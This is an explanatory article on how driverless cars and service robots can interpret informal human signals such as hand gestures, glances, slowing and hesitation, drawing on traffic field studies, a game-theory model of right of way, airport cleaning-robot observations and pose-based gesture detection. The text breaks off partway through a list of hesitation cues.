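# How AI agents can read ambiguous human signals in shared physical spaces

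## How people settle who goes first without words

People who share a street, pavement or corridor repeatedly have to settle who goes first, and they mostly do it without speaking. They slow down, edge forward, look up, wave a hand, or stand still a moment longer than they need to. No law or code fixes what most of these acts mean, yet strangers usually get past one another without trouble. Driverless cars and shuttle buses, pavement delivery robots, and cleaning robots in stations and shops now share these spaces. Such machines, which sense, decide and move by themselves among people, are called agents. They have to fit into an arrangement that people worked out among themselves.

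### One crossing, second by second

Suppose a woman wants to cross a city street where there is no zebra crossing or traffic light. A car about 70 metres away is approaching at 50 km/h and will reach her in five seconds if it doesn't slow down.

At the start, the pedestrian is two steps from the kerb and turns her head towards the car. Within a second, the driver has seen her head turn and begins to brake gently. Neither has committed yet. By the third second, the car is about 30 metres away and has slowed to about 36 km/h, enough for her to notice. She has stopped at the kerb and is looking at the windscreen. The driver lifts a hand from the wheel, palm up. At the fifth second, with the car about 15 metres away and travelling at just over 20 km/h, she leans forward and steps out, which commits them both. Halfway across, she raises a hand.

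Experiments support this order of events. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* reviews 15 recent papers and finds that people communicate mainly through movement at first, then use deliberate gestures more often as they get closer. In one of those papers, Theisen and colleagues had people walk on a treadmill in virtual reality. Head movements were the main early clue that someone meant to cross, and walking speed became the clue later. Pedestrians may also judge a car differently as it approaches. Tzigieras (2025) modelled their beliefs about whether a car would stop. Because the model did poorly on cars that held a constant speed, Tzigieras conjectures that pedestrians rely on expectation while the car is far off and on its braking as it comes near.

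### Implicit and explicit signals

Anything the woman or the driver did that helped the other judge what would happen next was an informal signal, provided no law or code fixes its meaning. Such signals are either implicit or explicit, and *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest test for telling them apart. An implicit signal changes how the person making it moves or what that person perceives, and also gives others information. The driver's braking slowed the car and also showed a willingness to let her cross. An explicit signal, like the driver's upturned palm or the woman's raised hand, changes neither and works only through its effect on others. Horns and indicator lights are explicit too, though an indicator has a legal meaning and so is not informal.

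An action can be a signal even if the person didn't intend it as one. A driver who brakes for a pothole still gives a woman waiting to cross a misleading signal that she can go first.

Looks are hard to classify. By this test, her glance at the windscreen is implicit, because she looks in order to see. But *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) classes eye contact as explicit, along with hand-waving. When a writer reports that explicit signals are common or rare, it is worth checking whether they counted looks as explicit.

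Drivers and pedestrians rarely gesture to each other on ordinary city roads. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, sent observers to six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, where one watched the pedestrian and another the driver. Across 701 interactions, about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Two drivers flashed their headlights and nobody used the horn, but 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. The observers did not record whether the driver looked back, because they had found in a pilot that they could not establish eye contact with certainty. Nearly all the traffic was on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and Lee and colleagues expected more gestures at lower speeds, at close quarters, and when both sides get stuck.

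The evidence is mixed on whether low speed prompts people to gesture. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol (2022) analysed video from a small electric car that a person drove at about 7.6 km/h through shared areas of a Sydney campus. Of the 304 pedestrian reactions they counted, 108 involved a change of path and only two involved a gesture for the car to go first. Low speed alone therefore doesn't seem to prompt gestures, although this driver kept direct communication to a minimum, and people may well gesture less at someone who never gestures back. Doubt about whose turn it is seems to explain gesturing better. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than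 in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to settle the right of way, while pedestrians gestured to say thank you.

An agent that ignored every gesture would therefore handle most encounters well, but it would go wrong in the few where other cues were scarcest.

### One raised hand, several meanings

In *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) printed four pictures of pedestrians making hand gestures, with the context removed, and asked readers to guess what each gesture meant. The answers were yielding, asking for the right of way, showing gratitude, and greeting a person across the street. They point out that such signals have no official set and that most are ambiguous.

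A raised hand can look the same and mean different things, so people interpret it by where the person is standing and looking, when she raises it, and what the driver has just done. If the woman at the kerb raises her hand in the first second, while she is still walking and the car is at full speed, she is asking the driver to let her cross. If she raises it in the third second, standing well back from the kerb with the car already slowing, she is probably telling the driver to go ahead. If she raises it halfway across, in front of a car that has given way, she is thanking the driver. And if she is looking at a friend on the far pavement, the gesture has nothing to do with the car.

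Other signals are just as ambiguous. In the studies that Markkula and colleagues collected, drivers flashed their headlights to let someone else go first, to announce that they would go first themselves, and to urge a slower driver ahead to speed up or move over. A driver who slows down may be doing so for somebody else, though slowing seems a more reliable signal because the driver has to give something up. At the Leeds junction, Lee and colleagues recorded 58% of vehicles slowing for other traffic and only 30% slowing for the pedestrian under observation.

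### Why one of them has to give way

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this problem compactly. A collision would be very bad for both parties, and each would prefer to go first. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the woman's payoff and the second is the driver's. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters for the main point.

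| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Woman goes | −100, −100 (collision) | 2, 1 (she crosses first) |
| Woman waits | 1, 2 (the car passes first) | 0, 0 (both stand still) |

If the driver is going to go, the woman does better to wait, since 1 beats −100. If the driver is going to wait, she does better to go, since 2 beats 0. The same is true for the driver. That leaves two orderly outcomes, in which one person goes and the other waits. Both people do better in either of these than if both had gone or both had waited. Even the one who waits benefits, because the other clears the way and the waiting ends. Each would slightly prefer to be the one who goes first.

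The table doesn't determine which of them should go first. Suppose they cannot signal, no rule or custom separates them, and each goes with probability p. This is stable only when going and waiting have the same expected payoff, which means −100p + 2(1 − p) = p, so p is 2/103, or about 2%. Both would then stand still about 96% of the time, and would still collide once in roughly 2,650 tries. Each would average a payoff of about 0.02, whereas waiting while the other goes gives a payoff of 1. A signal is valuable because it gets both people into the same good cell. Someone who waves to mean "you go" also promises to wait, and together these two actions identify one cell of the table.

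A real pedestrian loses far more in a collision than a driver does, but lowering her payoff from −100 to −10,000 does not change the two orderly outcomes.

### Walkers as vehicles

In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman described both walkers and drivers as "vehicular units". Each unit is a shell with a human pilot, usually inside it. The shell can be a ship, a car, or just a pedestrian's clothes and skin. Two habits let these units pass each other. One is externalisation, or "body gloss", in which people use the whole body to show where they are heading, how fast, and how set they are on that course. The other is scanning, which hardly anyone is aware of doing. A walker on an American pavement glances at oncoming people when they are three or four paving squares away, judges from their course that there will be no collision, and then stops attending to them.

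When a glance isn't enough, a walker may take a definite line, wait until the other person is looking, and check that they have seen it. If that fails, one person proposes who goes first and the other agrees. Goffman noticed that it helps to propose the arrangement that slightly favours the other person. In the terms of the table, the proposer gives up a possible 2 for a nearly certain 1.

People also travel as what Goffman called a "with", two or more people who move as one unit. In the Sydney recordings, members of a group usually stepped to the same side, and in 25 of the 304 reactions somebody warned companions about the car. In only two, a person separated from friends to get out of the way. This matters for a machine that counts people individually, because four friends may be negotiating as one party, and one of them may put out a hand to hold back another rather than to signal to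 the vehicle.

Pedestrians can twist out of the way at the last instant, and a bump seldom hurts, so informal understandings dominate on pavements, while formal ones are central on roads. Delivery and cleaning robots work under the looser customs of pavements, but they probably can't dodge as pedestrians can. Nearly all the measurements come from traffic, and it is much less certain how well they apply to corridors and shops.

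### Where the rules run out

Formal rules would settle the matter if they always named who goes first and everyone obeyed, but they don't cover some situations. Under New York's driving manual, a driver at a junction without signs or signals must yield to a car arriving at the same time from the right. But *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when two cars arrive from opposite directions and both are turning left, neither has a clear right of way, so the drivers must negotiate. The same is true of nearly every encounter on streets where planners have deliberately removed kerbs, markings and signs.

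Elsewhere a rule exists, but people follow it loosely. At the Munich zebra crossing, where pedestrians have priority, only about three-quarters of vehicles slowed for them. Following rules too strictly can also be dangerous. Rasouli and Tsotsos retell a case from Johnston of a woman so cautious at yield and stop signs that she had four accidents in four years. She was not legally at fault in any of them, and in three, another vehicle hit her from behind. This is a single anecdote, but a driverless car that follows every rule exactly is in much the same position.

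### What the empty seat leaves out

A pedestrian at the kerb can see which way a human driver's head is pointing, take it as a sign that the driver has noticed her, and wait for a nod or a wave to confirm it. Markkula and colleagues observe that an automated vehicle's sensors usually do not turn towards what they detect, so pedestrians cannot use them in the same way. People can still read the vehicle's movement. *Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2022) sorts such movement into five basic elements, including gaps, speed and position. But when a driverless car stops, people may be unable to tell why it stopped or for whom, which Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen have named the halting problem.

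It is easy to exaggerate how much people rely on seeing a driver. About half of the pedestrians whom Lee and colleagues questioned in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Lee and Domeyer report a Dutch experiment by Berge and colleagues in which a hidden person drove a seemingly empty car past cyclists. Only 30% noticed without prompting that the driver was missing, and the figure rose to 98% after the experimenters prompted them. So the empty seat probably makes little difference when a car approaches at speed and brakes early and plainly. It matters in slow, close encounters where it is unclear who will go first, which is also when human drivers tend to wave.

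Like Goffman's walkers, an agent in such an encounter must both read people, which walkers do by scanning, and be readable to them, which walkers manage through body gloss. It can succeed at one and fail at the other. A car may interpret the woman's wave correctly and stop for her, but leave her wondering whether it has broken down. Another may signal clearly that it is giving way, but only because it misread a man's greeting to a friend.

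When two drivers settle who goes first, each one's next move depends on the other's last one. Yang and colleagues put 50 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator, where they met three versions of an automated car at junctions without traffic lights. One version always yielded and another always went. The third used a model trained on encounters between human drivers, and kept adjusting to the driver it met. Drivers hesitated less and felt less stress with the third version than with the other two.

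## Finding out which signals people use in a given place

Developers of an agent that reads informal signals first need to find out which signals people use where it will work. Borrowing a list from another city is risky. *SinD 2.0* (2026) compares drone recordings of junctions with traffic lights in several cities. Its measures include the accepted gap, which is the time margin drivers accept when they cut across other traffic without a protecting signal, and the range of speeds and accelerations, which was widest in Changchun, in north-east China. A driver or an agent used to a calmer city could mistake an ordinary turn in Changchun for aggression.

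Researchers study a place in two ways. In video ethnography, they record ordinary encounters and replay a few of them move by move to work out what people were doing. In counting studies, they define some behaviours in advance and tally them over hundreds of encounters. Most teams will need both, probably starting with video, because they have to notice a signal before they can count it.

### Reading a signal from the reply

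Video ethnographers work out what a signal such as a wave meant by looking at what the next person does, because a recording of the signal alone doesn't show its meaning. If a car slows and a pedestrian steps off the kerb, she took the slowing as an offer to let her cross. She was right if the car then stops, but if the driver sounds the horn instead, the car was slowing for some other reason. The approach comes from conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns in talk.

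*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes fieldwork by a small group of social scientists at the carmaker Nissan. In one example, a woman at a four-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, holds her partner back and waves a driver on. The driver waves the couple on instead, and they cross. From the first wave alone, two researchers could disagree about whether she was making an offer, a request or a greeting. The driver's reply makes an offer by far the most likely reading, because the driver turned it down by making the same offer back, which the couple then accepted.

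Finding out which signals people use takes a long time, because timing matters as well as order. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) point out in *Walking with Robots* that a movement can mean something different if it comes even a second later. They filmed cleaning robots in a European airport for six hours, divided up the footage and watched all of it. They picked out forty incidents, each lasting between ten seconds and three minutes. Some had gone wrong, and others were especially smooth, strange or typical. After going through all forty together, they transcribed 22 clips of a minute or less.

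On video, a pedestrian who notices a driver's offer and decides not to take it can look just like one who didn't notice. To address this, Nissan's group set up cameras at city junctions and stopped people to ask about the encounter they had just had. They also travelled alongside drivers and walkers, and later invited them to comment on the recordings. People's accounts of their own half-conscious habits aren't very reliable, but they can rule out some interpretations of the video.

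### Five elements of movement

Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen used this kind of analysis on video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. Their five elements of movement are gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences. Everyday driving supplies a simple example of each:

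- A driver in a slow queue lets the gap ahead grow at the mouth of a side road. This offers the space to a car waiting there, and closing the gap refuses it.
- A driver approaching someone at the kerb keeps up speed, or even accelerates. This refuses to let the person cross, while slowing early would offer it.
- A car edges out of a side road until its bonnet shows past the parked cars. By changing its position, the driver requests room.
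- A driver in dense traffic indicates well before there is space to change lanes. The light officially announces a lane change, but here it also requests a gap.
- Two cars meet in a street too narrow for both, and one stops beside a driveway where the other can get past. This stop is an offer. Stopping nose to nose and staying there is a refusal.

No element of a signal means much by itself. A car that slows with its indicator on is probably about to turn, and a pedestrian who took the slowing as an offer to let them cross could step into its path. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown describes varying speed to show intention as a fundamental skill that computers struggle with.

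Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in a study that Lee and Domeyer review, linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that two people could meet in the same virtual street. Drivers who weren't going to yield moved sideways away from the pedestrian, while those who were going to yield moved towards them. Presumably a driver who means to pass wants more clearance. A team that relied on common sense might take moving away as a courtesy and wrongly expect the driver to yield.

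The five elements describe vehicles, so they leave out what people do with their bodies. Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) modelled encounters between drivers and cyclists at a Swedish junction without traffic lights. They found that drivers relied on movement, but that a cyclist's glances and pedalling also affected whether drivers yielded. A cyclist can stop pedalling and hardly lose any speed, so an agent that tracked only speed and position would miss that signal. Lee and Domeyer, who report these findings, add that professional drivers yielded less often than others.

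Movement also seems to matter most indoors, at least in warehouses. *But Where Are You Going* combines five studies of people working near mobile robots in a large warehouse. The workers cared most about how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently, how much distance they kept, whether they gave people priority, and whether they showed that they had sensed someone. But warehouse workers have time to learn how a robot behaves, whereas someone passing through a station may encounter it only once.

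### Turning a practice into code

Nissan hired social scientists to produce findings that engineers could program, with mixed results. The scientists' clearest success was a practice they called piggybacking.

At a four-way stop in the United States, drivers are supposed to go in the order they arrive, and if that leaves a conflict, the car on the right goes first. Suppose a blue car arrives before a yellow one, but a red car is crossing in front of the blue car and blocking it. The yellow car has a clear path, so its driver piggybacks on the red car, going ahead of the blue car while the red car is still crossing. This breaks the rule, but other drivers accept it because the blue car couldn't have used the time anyway. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin also saw pedestrians piggyback on other pedestrians, and cars piggyback on slower bicycles.

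Piggybacking was easy for the engineers to add, leaving aside whether an agent should break a traffic rule to follow a custom. Their software already tracked the order of arrival and what counted as a clear path. The new behaviour needed roughly two more checks, one for whether something was blocking the vehicle whose turn it was and one for whether the agent's own path was free. The order of arrival can still be unclear, because cars stop at different distances from the line or roll without quite stopping, and two drivers can honestly disagree about who arrived first.

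Other findings were much harder to hand over to the engineers, who wanted state transition diagrams. These show the states a person can be in, such as "waiting" and "crossing", with arrows for the events that move the person from one to another. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin give three cases that fit such diagrams badly. In San Francisco, a man waiting in a group at a red light followed when somebody else crossed early. Elsewhere, two women stepped into the road as if to cross, then stopped, looked around and pointed. The driver waiting for them understood that they were working out where to go, and drove on. In southern California, a woman took a large step into the road behind a parked car because she was its driver and was walking round to her door.

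In these cases, each person's relationship to a group, a companion or a parked car explains their next move. A diagram could include posture, gaze and position, which are all visible, but it couldn't cover every such relationship. Someone could add states for a driver walking to their own car, a passenger and a person unloading shopping, and there would always be more to add.

Some of this difficulty comes from the methods used in 2016. A team today would more likely train a model on recordings than write out every transition by hand. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin granted that machine learning makes the engineering a little easier, but denied that it amounts to judgement. Whether or not they were right, training doesn't remove the need for fieldwork. A model can learn that the woman is going to her own car only if the recordings include enough such cases and preserve the details that show where she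 is going, and people find out which details those are by watching.

*Formalizing Human Machine Communication in the Context of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a study in which researchers filmed drivers, passengers and the surrounding traffic from instrumented cars, and analysts sorted what they saw into categories. The team then designed a small formal language to describe exchanges between drivers and pedestrians precisely, aiming to build these exchanges into an autonomous vehicle's driving strategy. This makes the step from footage to software explicit, so others can check it. However, the language can't describe an exchange that fits none of the analysts' categories.

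### Cleaning robots in an airport

Most of this evidence comes from roads, where a machine can infer a good deal about what each area is for from lanes and kerbs. An airport hall has far fewer markings. Brown, Pelikan and Broth followed two commercial cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in three public areas of an airport. They studied the robots' difficulties to learn what people do so easily that nobody notices it, not to evaluate the robots.

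Some of the trouble arose when the robot crossed people's paths. A couple were crossing the hall near a mother and child who weren't with them. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way in time, but it stopped directly in front of them, and both pairs stopped too. After a few seconds, they started round it on either side. The robot then set off again into the new path of the mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child almost into a run to get past. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, who watched online videos of driverless cars, named this the halting problem. Pedestrians keep adjusting to each other, so when one swerves, the other takes it as a request to adjust too, but the robot treated the swerve as an obstacle moving out of its way.

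The robots also couldn't tell who was with whom. At a café, a robot headed for the small gap between the first and second of three people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled, so the second person made the gap even bigger. The robot then turned and went round the far side of the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way. A gap in front of a waiting car is often an offer to go through, but a gap in a queue is just the space between two people. These people offered theirs only by stepping back, after the robot had already headed for it.

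A third kind of trouble concerned what a spot was for. One robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from a toilet entrance, where eight people were waiting or going in. The floor there kept emptying for a few seconds and filling up again. A returning traveller had just rejoined her companion when the robot started to move between them and their bags, so they had to snatch the bags away. The robot finally stopped in front of the toilet door. People seem to know without thinking that a suitcase on the floor belongs to the person beside it, and that someone standing outside a toilet is probably waiting for a friend.

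The way people use a spot can also change within minutes. A robot swept around a closed gate without bothering anyone until a plane arrived and passengers came out. It moved into the crowd and got stuck behind a luggage trolley, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The cleaners already knew about the problem and preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. A team studying a place should talk to workers like these early, since they may have known its daily patterns for years.

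These clips don't show how often cleaning robots cause trouble, because Brown, Pelikan and Broth chose them to make the problems easy to see. The researchers say the robots moved without difficulty much of the time and mostly avoided collisions. The delays were short, and the airport considered the machines a success. They also had to film from close to the robot in the long hallway, which may have changed what some passengers did. Still, the café queue alone is enough to show a team that a gap between two people can mean something other than free space.

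### Counting cues and encounters

Finding out how common a signal is requires counting, and four recent studies give an idea of what counting can add. Lee and Domeyer summarise three of them.

Felbel and colleagues (2025) had drivers on German motorways keep a verbal diary about lane changes, then sorted the cues the drivers mentioned. About 42% were implicit, such as a car drifting towards the next lane, 45% were about context, such as the spacing between vehicles, and only 13% were explicit, such as indicators. Context isn't a signal, because it isn't something a driver does. If a car is closing on a slow lorry and the next lane is empty, other drivers expect the car to pull out, even if it hasn't started to move sideways. An agent that tracked only signals would miss nearly half of what these drivers described. The figures cover only what drivers noticed and could put into words, though,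 and people do much of their scanning without being aware of it.

Pipkorn and colleagues (2025) studied encounters between drivers and pedestrians in the United States using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that inferred the unseen stages of each encounter from movement, gaze and waving. In 60% of encounters, both people sent cues to each other, usually near the beginning. Later on, only one of them was still sending any. Two-way exchange between people on the move was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, which suggests that road markings and signs partly replace the signals people would otherwise exchange. For an agent, the timing is probably the most useful finding. If it starts paying attention only when a pedestrian is close, it may have missed its chance to signal back.

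Zhang and Theisen (2025) measured how well people followed Germany's formal rule that whoever comes from the right has priority at junctions without signs or lights. Cyclists disregarded the rule more often than motorists. But all road users were more likely to give up their priority if they were turning right, if they had arrived later, or if the other person was already close to the middle of the road. Sensors can measure all of these conditions, so this custom should be about as easy to program as piggybacking, and much easier than recognising a woman on the way to her car.

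Şahin İppoliti and colleagues studied naturalistic data (recordings of unstaged behaviour) from Boston and found more gestures in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. They looked only at cases where the driver yielded. That was sensible for finding out which gestures go with yielding, but it leaves out every wave that a driver ignored, so their data can't show how well a gesture works.

Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*, studied how pedestrians' assertiveness relates to whether drivers yield. They filmed two crossings without traffic lights or stop signs and defined three levels of pedestrian assertiveness. A comparison like this can show whether drivers yield more often to more assertive pedestrians, but not whether assertiveness is the cause, because people may well step forward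 more assertively when the approaching car is already slow or far away.

### What a count decides in advance

Anyone who counts a behaviour has to define it first, and the definition can determine the result. *Driver Yielding Behavior*, from San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA), tells observers that a driver yields by stopping before the crossing and waiting until the pedestrian has cleared the lanes on the driver's side. If a driver slows early enough for a pedestrian to cross in front of the car without it stopping, both would say the driver let the pedestrian go first, but it isn't a yield under this definition. The observers at the Munich zebra crossing recorded slowing instead, so a team can't conclude from the two cities' rates that drivers in one are more polite.

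Under the same instructions, observers record an attempt to cross only when a pedestrian is within five feet of the street's edge, is standing or walking towards the crossing, and is looking for a gap in traffic. They leave out anyone on the kerb ramp who doesn't clearly intend to cross, so the count excludes the people an agent will find hard to read.

SFMTA also notes that when the first driver in a line of traffic doesn't yield, the drivers behind tend not to either. If twenty cars fail to stop, the first driver may have made the only independent decision, and an analyst who counts twenty will be far too confident in the result.

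Researchers usually have two people code the same clips and check how often they agree. At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, researchers coded 1,808 events involving drivers and other road users, and kept 1,738 for analysis. They checked 100 events for agreement, which ranged from 56% to 100% and was above the usual standard of 80% for 43 of the 45 variables.

Simple agreement between coders is a poor test for rare signals. Suppose four events in a hundred include a wave, and one coder spots all four while the other spots none. They still agree on 96 of the 100 events. For gestures, a team should instead take the events that at least one coder marked and count how many both marked. In this example, the count is zero.

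### How rare are gestures?

Researchers disagree about how much gestures matter. Lee and colleagues concluded from their six European sites that road users rarely communicate explicitly, which suggests that reading movement is enough for an agent. Şahin İppoliti and colleagues suggest in their title that automated vehicles "may need more than kinematics" (movement) in ambiguous situations. The numbers in this dispute are hard to compare because they are proportions of different things.

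| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Roads in Leeds, Athens and Munich | Drivers and pedestrians in 701 interactions | About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture |
| Wang and colleagues | Slow car on a Sydney campus | 304 pedestrian reactions | Two gestures for the car to go first |
| Felbel and colleagues | German motorways | Cues that drivers described | 13% explicit, including indicators |
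| Pipkorn and colleagues | Streets in the United States | Encounters | 60% included cues in both directions, whether movement, looks or waves |

Only the European and Sydney figures measure how common hand gestures are, and they are low. The 60% covers two-way exchanges, which include a glance answered by a slowing car, so it isn't evidence that people gesture a lot. The 13% is also weak evidence about gestures, because it includes indicators and a hand is hard to see at motorway speed.

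Gestures can be rare overall but common where they matter. In a made-up example of 1,000 encounters, it's clear who should go first in 950, and somebody gestures in 2% of those, or 19. In the other 50 it's unclear, and somebody gestures in 40%, or 20. The overall rate is 3.9%, about what Lee and colleagues found for drivers. An engineer who saw only that rate might leave gestures out, even though more than half of them occur in the 5% of encounters where it's unclear who should go first.

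The two findings are therefore compatible, and the evidence supports both. It is still unclear what makes a situation ambiguous enough for people to gesture. Unclear priority can't be the whole explanation, because the Sydney campus had little to settle who went first, yet people there hardly gestured. Perhaps people gesture when neither side can easily go round the other and both have already stopped, as at Nissan's four-way stop. If so, delivery robots on wide pavements will encounter fewer gestures than robots in doorways and lifts. This is a guess based on the studies here, but a team could easily check it by noting whether both parties had stopped before anyone raised a hand.

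Finding out what a gesture usually means at a particular site will take a lot of footage. At a gesture rate of 4%, the 701 European interactions include about 28 drivers who gestured, or fewer than five per site on average. That's too few to establish what a wave usually means at any one site. To collect 50 examples of drivers gesturing at a similar junction, a team would need to record about 1,250 encounters or film only at narrow and confusing spots.

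### The record to have before building

By the time a team starts building, it should have a written record of the place, with recordings to back it up. The record should contain at least the following:

- A map of what people use each spot for, and when this changes. In the airport, it would mark the café queue, the area outside the toilets, and the gates with their arrival times.
- Clips of each signal that include the reply and what happened after it. For every common signal, there should also be clips where the same movement meant something else.
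- Counts for each kind of situation separately, with the number of encounters behind each. They should include signals that got no response, and cases where nobody signalled at all.
- The range of gaps, speeds and distances that people accept there. The smallest accepted gaps deserve special care, because *SinD 2.0* treats them as the most important for safety and notes that rule-based traffic models often fail to reproduce them.
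- Customs that depart from the formal rules, such as piggybacking, with a note of whether other people objected.
- The cases that the researchers watched together and still couldn't agree on.

Each entry should also record what a person had to see to understand the signal. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin found formal models hard to write partly because they didn't know which social actions the car's software could recognise. An entry for the café queue might record that the space between two people is not an offer, but that someone who steps back while looking at the robot is making room for it. The engineers would then know that the robot has to detect the step and where the person is looking, and that a map of free floor won't be enough.

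## Detecting gestures, glances and hesitation

To detect that someone in a café queue has stepped back while looking at it, a robot needs software that turns camera images into a description of what the person did. The description should contain cues that anyone can check against the video, such as "right hand at head height for 0.8 seconds, body facing the agent", and leave out interpretations such as "she is thanking us", which also depend on context.

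Most systems get to a cue in about five steps:

1. A detector finds each person in the image and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around them.
2. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, so that it follows each person over time.
3. A pose estimator marks body points such as the shoulders, hips and wrists.
4. Simple calculations turn the tracks and points into measurements, such as walking speed, head direction and hand height.
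5. A classifier, which has learned from examples that people labelled, names the act.

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) describes much the same pipeline but adds the vehicle's own motion as an input. Many agents also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because walking speed is hard to work out from a single camera. Mistakes early in the pipeline carry through to the end. For example, if the tracker swaps two people as they walk past each other, both will seem to have turned round on the spot.

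### Gestures

Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, show how this works for hand gestures. They took 180 outdoor clips of people facing a camera and used software that marks 17 body points. Raw pixel positions are little use, because a person looks bigger when closer. So they measured every point from the middle of the hips, in units of torso length, which they took as the average of the four distances between shoulders and hips:

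hand position = (hand − middle of hips) ÷ torso length

If a woman's wrist is 90 pixels above her hips and her torso is 60 pixels long, her wrist is 1.5 torso lengths above her hips. When she is half as far from the camera, both pixel measurements double and the ratio is still 1.5.

Each clip was described by 76 numbers, of which 71 covered posture, such as the average height of each wrist, and five covered the speed and acceleration of the hands. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then sorted the clips into "Stop", "Go", "Thank & Greet" and "No Gesture". It classified 83% of clips correctly from posture alone, 67% from movement alone and 87% from both. Always choosing the most common class would be correct about 29% of the time.

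"Stop" had the lowest accuracy because people also raise a hand to thank or greet someone. It was recognized 71% of the time, up from 59% with posture alone. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 clips, 17 of them "Stop" gestures. If so, adding movement corrected only two "Stop" clips. This shows that the method can work, but gives little indication of how well it would work on a street.

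Recognising gestures would also be harder on a street. Mahdi and colleagues used clips that showed one person each and trimmed them to the frames containing the gesture, whereas an agent has to work out when a gesture starts and ends. The 17 points stop at the wrist, so a thumbs-up looks like any other raised forearm. The most useful single measurement was the speed of the left hand, which they attributed to people on the right side of the road gesturing with their left hand. A system that learned this could do worse with people on the other side.

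Because gestures are rare, even a good detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pedestrians gesture, and a detector catches 90% of them but also reports a gesture for 5% of the other pedestrians. It will report 45 real gestures and about 48 false ones.

### Glances

To detect a glance, the software usually estimates where the head is pointing. If it finds both ears with the nose midway between them, the person is facing the camera, and if it finds only one ear, the head is turned. It can then record when the turn began, how long it lasted and whether it happened again. The eyes are usually too small to measure, so the software will miss a person who moves only her eyes. In footage 1,920 pixels wide from a wide-angle dashboard camera, for example, a head 20 metres away is fewer than ten pixels across.

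In Theisen and colleagues' treadmill experiment, which Lee and Domeyer summarise, head movement was the early cue and walking speed came later. An agent that can't make out heads at a distance therefore has to wait for the later cue, and has less time to slow down. A second camera with a narrower view of the kerb would probably help.

Rasouli and Tsotsos wrote in 2018 that pedestrians often make eye contact with drivers before crossing. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) tested whether pedestrians could do this. They ran two online experiments with 180 people each, using photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 metres in nine lighting conditions, including glare and night. One group said whether there was a driver, and the other said where the driver was looking.

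At 15 metres, 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see". Even at 5 metres, 60% were. When participants did judge the driver's gaze, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet 66% of participants had said beforehand that they try to make eye contact when they cross. The share who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to make eye contact fell from 79% before the test to 53% after it.

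AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians mostly decide from the car's movement, and may later credit eye contact when they had judged from the braking that the car would stop. People probably see less in photographs on a home computer than they would on the street, so the true figures may be somewhat better, but the gap is large. The woman in the example crossing stepped out when the car was 15 metres away. She probably couldn't have told where the driver was looking, and would probably have missed the palm the driver raised at 30 metres.

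When a pedestrian turns her head towards an agent, the agent can infer that she is probably watching it, but it shouldn't infer that she has seen anything behind the windscreen or that she expects it to let her cross.

The length of a look may also be informative. Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians*, tested this off the road with a robotic wheelchair moving at up to 1 metre per second. Ten people in their twenties wore eye-tracking glasses and met the wheelchair about 20 times with a rider steering it, then about 20 times with nobody in it. They believed the empty wheelchair reacted to them by itself, but an experimenter was secretly stopping it by remote control, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz.

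After each encounter with the wheelchair, participants rated how well they had understood what it was going to do. When the wheelchair was empty, people who looked at it longer tended to report understanding it less well (a correlation of −0.53, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link). When it had a rider, the correlation was only −0.19. Most participants said they had paid little attention to the wheelchair when it had a rider because they expected the rider to avoid them.

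A long look is therefore weak evidence that someone is confused. A correlation of −0.53 means the ratings account for only about 28% of the variation in looking time, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the looking may have been out of curiosity. They also compared each person's looks with that person's own average, which an agent meeting a stranger doesn't have. Still, the response they recommend is easy to carry out. If someone keeps looking after the agent has shown its intention, the agent should show it more clearly.

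### Hesitation

Hesitation has no agreed measure, so a team needs a working definition. A reasonable one is that a person hesitates when she starts or prepares to move into the agent's path, then slows, stops or goes back although nothing is blocking her. Software can look for this in three forms:

- Her walking speed falls sharply, say by half within a second, while the way ahead is clear.
- Her hips move forward over her feet and back again without a step, which is a shift of weight.
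- She puts a foot off the kerb and takes it back.

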